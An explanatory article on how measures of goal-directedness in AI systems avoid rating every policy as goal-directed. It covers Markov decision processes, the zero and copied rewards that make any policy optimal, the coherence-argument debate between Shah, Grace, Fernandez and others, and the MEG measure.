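# How goal-directedness measures avoid calling every policy goal-directed

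## Policies, rewards and what a goal-directedness measure computes

A goal-directedness measure takes a system's behaviour and a model of its surroundings, and returns a number for how well the pursuit of a goal explains that behaviour. The system may be an animal, a thermostat or a neural network. Researchers in AI safety want such a number because many of the harms they worry about would come from systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Philosophers have been interested in goal-directedness for longer, because the capacity to pursue goals is a large part of what they mean by agency. Several existing measures build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the idea that an observer may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour.

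Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate the idea with cases from Dennett. Newton's laws directly give the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

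Turning this idea into a number requires precise models of an environment, behaviour and a goal. All three come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards.

### States, actions and policies

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states the system can be in, a set of actions the system can take, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto call the decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment.

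Transitions can be uncertain. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) run tests on a gridworld, a map of squares on which the system moves step by step. Wind pushes the system one square further up than intended with probability 0.3. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls stationary and deterministic, always choose the same action in a given state. Other policies assign a probability to each action in each state, and the most general policies can also depend on the entire past. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ stationary deterministic policies. For example, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tested their measure in environments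 with ten states and four actions, which have $4^{10}$ such policies, a little over a million.

A much smaller environment is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The two-state world has states A and B and two actions, "stay" and "move". "Stay" always leaves the system where it is, and "move" always takes it to the other state. There are therefore four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Action in A | Action in B | Path from A | Path from B |
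| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seek A | stay | move | A, A, A, A, … | B, A, A, A, … |
| Seek B | move | stay | A, B, B, B, … | B, B, B, B, … |
| Always stay | stay | stay | A, A, A, A, … | B, B, B, B, … |
| Always move | move | move | A, B, A, B, … | B, A, B, A, … |

The names "seek A" and "seek B" are only labels for pairs of actions, and a measure still has to determine whether the system seeks anything. An observer who only sees the system start in A cannot tell "seek A" from "always stay", because both remain in A and differ only in what they would do in B. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes the same limit for rewards. If two policies differ only in a state that the system never reaches, no reward of the kind it studies can rank one above the other. To avoid this ambiguity, a policy counts as optimal here only if it does best whether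 the system starts in A or B.

### Rewards and optimal policies

A reward function, or reward, assigns a number to what happens at each step. It represents a goal, and pursuing that goal means collecting as much reward as possible. Some authors call it a "utility function". Authors also differ over which of four possibilities they allow for what the number may depend on.

- **The state.** The reward pays 1 for every step that begins in A.
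- **The state and the action.** The reward pays 1 for choosing "stay" in A, and nothing for being in A and leaving.
- **The transition**, meaning the state, the action and the next state together. The reward pays 1 for a step that begins in B and ends in A.
- **The whole history.** The reward pays 1 for arriving in A, but only if the system has already been there exactly twice.

Each possibility includes the ones above it as special cases. In the two-state world, the transition adds no information beyond the state and action, because the action already determines the next state. In the windy gridworld it does, because the same action from the same square can lead to two different squares, and a transition-based reward can reward only one of those outcomes.

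Abel and colleagues allow rewards on states, state-action pairs and transitions but not on histories, partly because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes such rewards a doubtful target for learning. By contrast, *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward at each step as a function of every observation and action up to that point. Orseau and colleagues also let utility depend on the whole history in their general theory, but in their experiments it depends only on states.

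A system that runs for ever collects an endless sum of rewards, and endless sums are awkward to compare. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a set of lecture notes, has the standard illustration: a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 at every step both add up to infinity, so the totals give no ground for preferring the richer one. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is then

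$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t \,\middle|\, \pi, s_0 = s\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two policies in the MIT example are worth 10 and 20.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state. More than one policy can be optimal, and if the reward is zero everywhere, all of them are. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, as long as transitions and rewards depend only on the current state and action and do not change with time. For such rewards, we can therefore look for the best policy in the two-state world among the four in the table and ignore policies with memory.

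Suppose the reward is 1 for each step that begins in A and 0 for each step that begins in B, again with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seek A | 10 | 9 |
| Seek B | 1 | 0 |
| Always stay | 10 | 0 |
| Always move | about 5.26 | about 4.74 |

"Seek A" has the highest return, and this does not depend on the choice of 0.9. No policy can get a reward of more than 1 per step, and "seek A" gets 1 at every step when the system starts in A. When the system starts in B, every policy gets 0 at the first step because the system is still in B, and "seek A" gets 1 at every step after that. "Always stay" does equally well from A but gets no reward from B, so "seek A" is the only optimal policy. If B is rewarded instead, "seek B" is optimal by the same argument.

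For some sets of policies, no reward makes exactly those policies optimal. Abel and colleagues give an example in a world that also has two states and two actions. Two of its policies use each action in exactly one state, and no reward they allow makes only those two optimal. In the world with states A and B, these policies are "seek A" and "seek B". If both are optimal, staying and moving are equally good in A and equally good in B, so "always stay" and "always move" are also optimal.

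### From a policy to a score

The calculation so far starts with a reward and finds the best policy. A goal-directedness measure starts with a policy and an environment and computes a score for how well some reward accounts for the policy. It is easy to confuse with inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that also starts from a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define that method's task as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that many rewards typically fit, and proposed picking the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies.

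Inverse reinforcement learning thus assumes that the system is pursuing a goal and tries to infer which one. Orseau and colleagues object that this leaves open whether to treat the system as an agent at all. MacDermott and colleagues similarly say that they want to know to what extent a system is optimising a goal, whereas users of inverse reinforcement learning want to know which goal it is optimising. Suppose the system in the two-state world tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to move. An inverse method can still return a reward for it, such as zero everywhere, under which coin-tossing is as good as any other policy, but a goal-directedness measure should give the system a low score.

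The scores use different scales. Orseau and colleagues compute the probability, from 0 to 1, that the system is an agent rather than a "device", their word for a system better described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. Xu and Rivera compute a ratio that starts at 0 and has no upper limit, with 1 as the neutral value. MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) starts at 0, and its maximum rises with the number of decisions and the number of options at each one.

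Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no goal-directedness score can be objective, because it only measures how well a formal model fits the system. One can reject this conclusion and still accept the premise, because every measure depends on three choices its designers make before they see any behaviour.

**Which rewards to allow.** The narrowest option is a single reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses one, testing the language model GPT-OSS-20B in a gridworld with a goal square fixed beforehand so that standard algorithms could compute the optimal policy for comparison. Orseau and colleagues allow four rewards in their gridworld, one for reaching each of four coloured balloons. Xu and Rivera let the reward on every transition be any number between −1 and 1.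 A wider set can detect a goal that the designers did not think of, which helps when the system under study is unfamiliar.

A goal-directedness measure needs to assume how an agent with a given reward would behave. Perfect optimality is a poor assumption because, as Xu and Rivera remark, real agents will never be exactly optimal for any non-trivial reward. They suggest also counting policies whose expected reward falls within some margin of the best. Orseau and colleagues expect the agent to take the best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$, and they average over all values of $\varepsilon$. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of reward that a policy could reach and expect, at each level, the most random policy that reaches it.

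**What to compare with.** A good fit is little evidence of a goal if a system without one would have behaved the same way. Suppose the reward is for A, the agent picks the better action with probability 0.9, and an observer sees it do so on nine of ten steps. This exact record has probability $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.039, under the agent model and $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, if the system is tossing a coin. The record is therefore roughly 40 times more likely under the agent model. MacDermott and colleagues use random actions as their baseline. Xu and Rivera ask how likely the policy would be in a uniform draw from all policies. Orseau and colleagues make a stricter comparison, with what they call devices. In the gridworld, a device chooses its action based on the kind of square ahead and the last action taken. There are about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules of that form, including one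 that follows walls, so behaviour can be far from random without counting as goal-directed.

When more than one reward is allowed, the designers also have to decide how to combine them. MacDermott and colleagues give a policy the highest score it gets from any allowed reward. Orseau and colleagues take a weighted sum of the fit of all the rewards. Xu and Rivera in effect average too, since they use the probability that a randomly drawn reward leads to the policy.

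A crude measure for the two-state world shows the difference between scoring a policy by its best reward and scoring it by its average over all allowed rewards. Suppose three rewards are allowed, one for steps that begin in A, one for steps that end in A and one for steps that begin in B. A policy scores 1 on a reward if it is optimal for that reward and 0 if it is not. By the best reward, "seek A" and "seek B" both score 1. By the average, "seek A" scores 2/3 and "seek B" scores 1/3, only because two of the three rewards favor A. "Always stay" and "always move" score 0 by either method.

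Averaging over rewards also requires choosing weights, and if they are chosen badly, the score partly reflects how the list of rewards was drawn up. Orseau and colleagues suggest equal weights for a finite list, or weights that shrink as the reward's description gets longer. Using only the best-fitting reward needs no weights, but then a single reward that fits well, even an odd one, is enough for a high score, and adding rewards to the list can never lower a policy's score. With averaging, adding the same odd reward to a thousand others of equal weight changes the score by about a thousandth at most.

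So far, the reward can be 1 for every move, which makes "always move" optimal, just as "seek A" is optimal when the reward is for A. Every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward like this, so a measure that allows all rewards and uses the one that fits the policy best gives all of them the maximum score.

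## Why some reward makes any policy optimal

The reward for moving was easy to find because it was derived from the policy itself. The system always moves, so rewarding movement makes its policy optimal. The same method works for any policy in any environment. An even simpler choice is a reward that is always zero, which makes every policy optimal.

### A reward that is zero everywhere

Under a reward of zero, every policy is worth 0 and therefore optimal, including tossing a coin at every step.

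Inverse reinforcement learning ran into this problem at the start. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and lecture slides from Brown University (2024) reproduce the condition. Take a reward that depends only on the state. Write $R$ for the column of its values, $P_\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ for the matrix under a system that takes action $a$ in every state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

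$$(P_a - P_\pi)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \le 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state under the policy. So the condition is that no action leads, on average, to more valuable states than the policy's own action does. Everything on the left side of the inequality is multiplied by $R$, so a reward of zero turns the condition into $0 \le 0$, which holds for every policy.

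The same reasoning works when the reward may also depend on the action. In the two-state world with $\gamma = 0.9$, "always move" is optimal exactly when

$$r(A,\text{stay}) \le \frac{r(A,\text{move}) + 0.9\, r(B,\text{move})}{1.9} \quad\text{and}\quad r(B,\text{stay}) \le \frac{r(B,\text{move}) + 0.9\, r(A,\text{move})}{1.9}.$$

This means the reward for staying can be at most a weighted average of the rewards for the two moves. Many rewards meet this condition. One gives 1 for every move. Another gives 1 for leaving A and 0 for anything else, roughly like a courier who has to go back to the depot for each new parcel. The zero reward also meets the condition, with equality on both lines.

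Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward "trivial" on a set of policies if all of them have the same value under it. "Indifferent" is less ambiguous, because a reward can be trivial in other ways. Any constant reward is indifferent, but some rewards that vary are indifferent too. Suppose staying in A gives a reward of −1, leaving A gives −10, going from B to A gives +9 and staying in B gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy is then worth −10 from A and 0 from B. Starting from A, "always stay" gets −1 per step forever, which adds up to −10 after discounting, while "seek B" gets −10 once and 0 afterwards.

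This example uses potential shaping, which Skalse and colleagues use in one of their proofs. It assigns each state a number $\Phi$ (10 for A and 0 for B) and gives each step from $s$ to $s'$ the reward $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. In the discounted sum over a whole run, all the terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. A designer who excludes zero and constant rewards would therefore still have rewards that make every policy optimal.

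Tossing a coin at each step is optimal only if the reward is indifferent, meaning that staying and moving are equally good in A and equally good in B. Every policy is optimal under such a reward.

### A reward copied from the policy

Skalse and colleagues prove in an appendix that for any environment and any policy $\pi$, some reward makes $\pi$ optimal. The proof is one line long. Let

$$R(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ with positive probability,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

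No step pays more than 0, so no policy can be worth more than 0. The policy $\pi$ never takes an action that costs anything, so it is worth exactly 0, and it is optimal. For "always move", the rule charges 1 for every "stay", with these results:

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seek A | −10 | −9 |
| Seek B | −9 | −10 |
| Always stay | −10 | −10 |
| Always move | 0 | 0 |

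"Always move" is the only optimal policy, and the same rule makes any deterministic policy $\pi$ the only optimal one. A deterministic policy takes one action in each state, so that action is the only one without a penalty, and any policy that departs from $\pi$ in some state has a value below 0 from that state. This uniqueness requires a policy to be optimal from every starting state, since "seek A" and "always stay" behave the same in a system that only ever starts in A.

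The rule is less selective for random policies. If a system always stays when it is in A and tosses a coin when it is in B, the copied reward penalises only moving out of A, so "seek A" and "always stay" are also optimal. If a system tosses a coin everywhere, the copied reward penalises nothing and is zero.

A reward can also be copied from noisy behaviour if the hypothetical agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable, a common assumption known as entropy regularisation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterise all the rewards that lead to a given policy under this assumption. One of them gives each action a reward of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability with which the policy takes it. Suppose a system moves with probability 3/4 in both states. Moving then earns about −0.29 and staying about −1.39, for an average of −0.56 per step. The bonus is the entropy of a 3/4 to 1/4 choice,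 about 0.56 in natural units, so the total is exactly zero. Any other mix of moving and staying gives a negative total, so even a slightly random policy can be the unique optimum of a reward copied from it.

The proof gives 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for the rest because this works even when runs can end. Adding 1 to every step gives rewards of 1 and 0 instead, as in the reward for moving. If runs last forever, this raises every value by 10 and changes nothing else, but if runs can end, it can change which policy is best. Suppose the two-state world has a third action, "quit", that ends the run, and a system stays in A and quits in B. With rewards of 1 and 0, quitting in B earns 1 in total, while moving to A earns 0 for that step and then 1 per step forever, which is worth 9, so the system's policy is not optimal. With rewards of 0 and −1, quitting earns 0 and moving to A earns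 −1, so the proof still holds.

Rewards are much less flexible in how they can rank all the policies than in which policy they can make optimal. Skalse and colleagues analyse a world that differs from the one with A and B only in its action names and discount factor. Of the 24 possible strict orders of the four deterministic policies, only 12 come from some reward. But each policy ranks first in at least one of those 12, and a measure that only checks which policy is optimal does not use the rest of the order.

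### A reward on the whole history

Rewards on states and actions can single out only policies that depend on the current state alone. For example, suppose a system repeatedly stays twice and then moves. Starting from A, it visits A, A, A, B, B, B, A and so on, so in each state it sometimes stays and sometimes leaves. A reward on states and actions can make this behavior optimal only if staying and moving are equally good in both states, in which case every policy is optimal.

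If the reward can depend on the history, it is again easy to copy the system's policy into the reward. Let "move" give a reward of 1 if the system has stayed at least twice since its last move, let "stay" give 1 if it has stayed fewer times than that, and let everything else give 0. The system then gets 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. "Always stay" gets 1 on each of the first two steps and nothing after, for a discounted total of 1.9. "Always move" gets 0. Skalse and colleagues credit Leike and colleagues (2018) with the general result for policies with memory, and present their own proof as the analogue for policies without memory.

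The best-known example of a history-based reward involves a robot that just twitches, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used in an argument about advanced AI. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a utility function for such a creature. It returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation and 0 otherwise, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far. She also suggests that the creature might want the universe to unfold exactly as it does, twitches included, or might be indifferent between all outcomes, which again gives the zero reward.

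The same construction also works for inanimate objects. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez's reply to Shah, points out that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

### What these rewards do to a measure

The zero reward is trivial because every policy is optimal for it. Knowing that a system is optimal for the zero reward therefore doesn't help predict what the system will do.

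A copied reward rules out nearly every policy. In the two-state world it rules out three of the four deterministic policies, and in an environment with ten states and four actions it rules out all but one of more than a million. It is trivial because it is copied from the policy. Every policy has such a reward, so having one is no evidence about a particular policy.

The difference from an ordinary goal shows when the observer has seen only part of the behaviour. Suppose the observer has seen only that the system starts in A and moves to B. A reward for being in B fits this record and predicts, perhaps wrongly, that the system will stay there. A reward copied from the record is given for moving when the system is in A. It has no entry for B, because the observer does not yet know what the system does there, so it predicts nothing about what happens next. Fernandez makes the same complaint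 about the twitching robot's utility function, which he compares to explaining an event by saying that "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it".

How much the zero reward or copied rewards damage a goal-directedness measure depends on how the measure combines rewards. The crude measure uses three rewards, for steps that begin in A, end in A and begin in B. The table shows what happens if we add the zero reward to this list, or instead add the copied rewards of all four policies.

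| Rewards on the list | Scoring | Seek A | Seek B | Always stay | Always move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original three | Best | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The original three | Average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three plus zero | Best | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three plus zero | Average | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Three plus four copies | Best | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three plus four copies | Average | 3/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

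Scoring a policy by the reward it does best on fails completely if either indifferent or copied rewards are allowed. The zero reward alone gives every policy a perfect score, even one that acts by coin toss. A copied reward gives a perfect score only to the policy it was copied from, so it takes one for each policy for them all to score perfectly. Removing only one kind isn't enough, because "always move" is still optimal for a reward for moving when indifferent rewards are gone, and every policy is still optimal for the zero reward when copied rewards are gone.

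Averages keep the policies in the right order because each odd reward counts only by its weight, but the weights can add up. The environment with ten states and four actions has 1,048,576 deterministic policies. If we add a copied reward for each of them to a list of 1,000 ordinary rewards, all with equal weight, a policy that is optimal for every ordinary reward scores 1,001 out of 1,049,576, or just under 0.1%. A policy that only its own copy fits scores about a thousandth of that. We can still compare the two scores, but both are so small that they are hard to interpret on their own.

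Drawing rewards at random causes a different problem. Suppose the four numbers in a state-action reward for the two-state world are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The chance of drawing exactly the reward copied from "always move" is zero. But "always move" is optimal for every reward that meets the two inequalities given earlier, and the probability of meeting them is $\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{0.6}{3.61}\right)$, or about 29%. An even split among the four policies would give it 25%. So averaging over random rewards of this kind gives a substantial score to a policy that goes nowhere in particular, even though no one included its copied reward.

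Inverse reinforcement learning chooses among the many rewards that make an observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by a larger margin, and they add an adjustable penalty on the size of the reward's entries. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, this penalty encourages the reward to be non-zero in only a few states. On its own, the penalty would always select the zero reward. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the system has a goal, and neither preference does much to test that assumption.

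### What follows for arguments about goals

Shah brought up the twitching robot in response to an argument about advanced AI. According to coherence theorems, a decision maker whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and one that violates them can end up with a sure loss. Some people in AI safety concluded that a very intelligent system would avoid such losses, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals, possibly dangerous ones. Shah objected to the last step. As Fernandez summarises the objection, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not imply being goal-directed. Grace adds that not all behaviour threatens humanity, so if a notion of goal-directedness fits all behaviour, we cannot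 conclude that an AI is a threat because it is goal-directed in that sense.

The claim that some reward makes any policy optimal is hard to dispute logically, and neither Fernandez nor Grace disputes it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary of the debate, makes a similar point about a single run. Whatever history we observe, the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Most of the disagreement is about what still holds despite the objection.

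In the comments under Grace's essay, Shah accepts that coherence arguments describe how a system that cares about things will behave, provided that those things are likely to be simple. He disputes the claim that a system must care about things because it is superintelligent. He thinks it plausible, for example, that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies stored rules, would not care about anything. He also thinks that his argument alone should not greatly change anyone's estimate of whether people will build goal-directed AI, though it limits which arguments they can use to support that estimate.

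The problem may also lie in the setting of the theorems. A theory that accepts any utility function over whole histories gives no way to distinguish a twitching robot from a chess program, so the natural next step is to look for a setting that does. Designers of goal-directedness measures are more or less trying to do this, and it is compatible with everything Shah says.

Fernandez thinks Shah's argument is sound but misses an important connection. Nearly anything can be modelled as a utility maximiser, but for most things it is a bad idea. Suppose someone wants to send a friend a program that predicts a robot that only twitches. A short program could print "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world and select the behaviour with the highest utility, where the utility function gives 1 to the actual consequences of the twitching. The second program would be longer and would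 predict the robot no better. On Fernandez's account, a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling it as a utility maximiser. It seems goal-directed to an observer if modelling it that way is the observer's best way of predicting it. This is usually true of a chess program, because asking what you would do to win is easier than working through the source code by hand.

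Shah replies that this proves too much if it is meant as an argument for AI risk. Many people without technical expertise can best model a laptop as pursuing some goal, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. This is a fair objection to the version of the account that depends on the observer. It is weaker against the version based on the shortest program, since people's beliefs about their laptops do not affect how long a program has to be. Fernandez acknowledges that this length does depend on the programming language, so two people using different languages can disagree by up to a constant. Another commenter argues that to find out whether a system is best modelled as a utility maximiser, one has to work out its behaviour and compare it with that of many possible maximisers, and by then one could probably have determined directly whether the system is dangerous.

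Grace has two objections to Shah's argument as she reads it. First, it is about logical implication, while forecasts about AI are about probability. Coherence may rule out no behaviour and still make some behaviour more likely. Second, a program can look coherent from outside without being coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes it cannot use. An observer can always say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually has separate preferences for memberships and money, and weighs them differently each time, then the program, or whoever maintains it, has a reason to change it.

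To show that such internal differences are real, Grace describes two parked cars. In one, a couple is enjoying the view. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, so neither will let the car leave. The cars behave identically for now, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off. A goal-directedness measure must give both cars the same score if it has only a record of them parked, but it could tell them apart if it has the complete policy, including what happens after an hour of arguing.

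She also claims, explicitly as a guess, that becoming more coherent usually makes a system more goal-directed. For example, she expects a creature that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue ones to settle on about twelve, and thinks it unlikely to come to want one exact sequence of purchases. She concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it, and that it may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

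This last concession brings her close to Shah's view. In the comments, she distinguishes weakly having goals, meaning some drive towards something at least some of the time, from strongly having goals, meaning pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She says coherence pushes systems from weakly to strongly having goals. Shah agrees that this makes sense, though he does not know how strong the effect is. He doubts the earlier step, from being intelligent to weakly having goals.

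Richard Ngo raises a harder objection in the same discussion. If we define a utility function purely by behaviour, every agent maximises one, as Shah showed. Grace appeals to internal preferences instead, but Ngo points out that she does not say what those are, and that in a footnote she falls back on a tendency to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others, which is behaviour again. He compares utility to the health points of a video game character. Health points clearly have something to do with real health, and one could prove theorems about them, such as that having more is always good, but nobody knows how to measure them in a human body. Daniel Kokotajlo answers that a theorem showing how to ration medical care by health points would still be a great advance. Ngo accepts this for deciding which patient to treat first, but would not want anyone to design an artificial liver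 using health points.

Ngo's criticism applies to goal-directedness measures because most of them rely only on behaviour. Adam Shimi, who also took part in the discussion, thinks the mistake is to treat every utility function as equally meaningful. He argues that a function that encodes one exact trajectory does not look like a goal, and he expects that adding structure to restrict the set of functions would capture most of what matters about goal-directedness. Ngo doubts this because he thinks an account of goals has to refer to the concepts and desires inside the system.

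## Scoring a policy against random behaviour

Shimi suggests shrinking the set of utility functions. Another option is to keep the whole set but give a policy credit for a reward only if a system acting at random would be unlikely to do as well. A policy then gets no credit for being optimal for the zero reward, because random behaviour does equally well.

The rule also keeps a policy from counting as goal-directed just because its reward is easy to get. Suppose a mouse chooses among 20 doors, and 19 of them have cheese behind them. A mouse that finds cheese has done as well as possible, but picking at random would succeed 95% of the time, so its success is little evidence that it was looking for cheese. If only one door has cheese, random picks succeed 5% of the time, and a mouse that finds it day after day is probably looking for it.

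MEG, the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, turns this rule into a number.

### MEG for a single decision

Their running example is also about a mouse. The mouse starts in the centre of a grid, sees cheese to its left or right (each with probability 1/2), and moves left or right. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise.

The calculation starts from the range of expected utilities that policies can attain. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese gets −1, one that always walks towards it gets 1, and mixtures of the two policies give every value in between.

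The next step is to find the most random policy that attains each attainable value. Randomness is measured by entropy, which for a single choice is $-\sum p \log p$ and is highest when all options are equally likely. For example, a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side has an expected utility of 0.6. So does a lopsided mouse that always gets the cheese when it is on the left and gets it with probability 0.6 when it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of about 0.50 and the second about 0.34, so the first represents the value 0.6. The justification is the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 and which selects, from the distributions that meet the requirements, the one that assumes least beyond them. This gives a family of model policies, one for each level of competence, so a system can count as pursuing the cheese without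 being perfect at it.

The last step is to check how well the best model in the family predicts the real mouse. Predictive accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choices the mouse makes. MEG is this accuracy minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

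Here $\Pi_U$ is the family of model policies for the utility function $U$, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. $\pi'(D)$ is the probability of the choice at decision $D$ under the model policy $\pi'$, given the system's situation, and $|D|$ is the number of options at $D$.

For the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best model also gives that move probability 0.8. Its accuracy is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$. A uniform guess has accuracy $\log\frac{1}{2} = -0.69$, so MEG is 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, so its accuracy is 0 and MEG is 0.69.

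| Mouse | Goes to cheese on the left | Goes to cheese on the right | MEG for cheese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always towards the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Usually towards the cheese | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Lopsided | 1 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left scores 0, even though it is completely predictable. It gets the cheese half the time, as a coin-tossing mouse does, so the only model that matches its utility is a coin toss. It is more predictable than the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, but this does not raise its score because the extra predictability does not bring it more cheese. MEG for a fixed utility function therefore counts only regularity that affects the utility.

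The score in the last row is deliberate. MacDermott and colleagues want to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on a utility function is an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely to happen by accident as always finding it. They note that one could give a negative sign to any policy that does worse than random, but they leave the sign out for simplicity.

They also interpret the score as the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. The logarithms are natural, so a score of 0.69 means that each decision doubles the likelihood of the goal-directed model relative to the random one, and 0.19 means a factor of about 1.2. The evidence adds up over decisions. A mouse that goes to the cheese nine times in ten scores 0.37 per decision, or 3.7 over ten decisions, a factor of about 40.

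Taking the maximum over a whole family of models also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utility function. In an older approach from inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst builds one model policy from the utility function, with choice probabilities proportional to $e^{U}$. Doubling the utility function then makes the model choose the option with the highest utility more often. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, this improves the accuracy of the prediction from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the goal is the same. MEG gives both utility functions the same score because they have the same family of model policies.

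### Bounds, and rewards that nobody can influence

MEG is never negative. The model policies always include acting uniformly at random, since that is the most random way of getting the utility that random action gets, so the best model is at least as accurate as a uniform guess. MEG also cannot exceed $\sum_D \log|D|$, because no probability exceeds 1 and so no logarithm in the accuracy term exceeds 0. With ten decisions among four options each, this maximum is about 13.9. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function, or the only worst one.

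MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards a utility function that it has no influence on. If nothing the system does affects the utility, all policies have the same expected utility. The most random policy with that expected utility is the uniform one, so the family contains only the uniform policy. MEG is the accuracy of the best predictor in the family minus the accuracy of a uniform guess, so here it is zero.

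The zero reward, which made the crude measure fail, gives every policy the same total. MEG can still include it among the candidate rewards, because it gives every policy a score of 0 and is never the best reward. The proof relies only on all policies getting the same total, so it also covers rewards that vary from step to step but add up to the same amount whatever the system does.

A policy also scores low when the reward is easy to get. With cheese behind 19 of 20 doors, the most random policy that always finds cheese picks each of the 19 doors with probability 1/19. A mouse that always finds cheese then scores $\log 20 - \log 19$, about 0.05. With cheese behind a single door, it scores $\log 20$, about 3.0.

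Rajcic and Søgaard think that definitions like this one are too permissive. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese. No strategy beats any other, so all are optimal, and wandering looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that, by such definitions, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They accept that the proof gives this mouse a score of 0, but point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour can get there, so all behaviours are "equally goal-directed toward the cheese". This is true, but it does little harm if the score measures evidence. A score of 0 then means that the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence that it wants cheese. The mouse might still want it, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn against reading a low score as a lack of interest.

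Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse next to a black hole, where every move ends in the same place. They doubt that the theorem covers this case, because the answer depends on what "affecting" the utility means. The theorem as stated assumes that no causal path leads from the decision to the utility, and here one could draw such a path. But every move leads to the same utility, so the uniform policy is again the only model and the score is 0.

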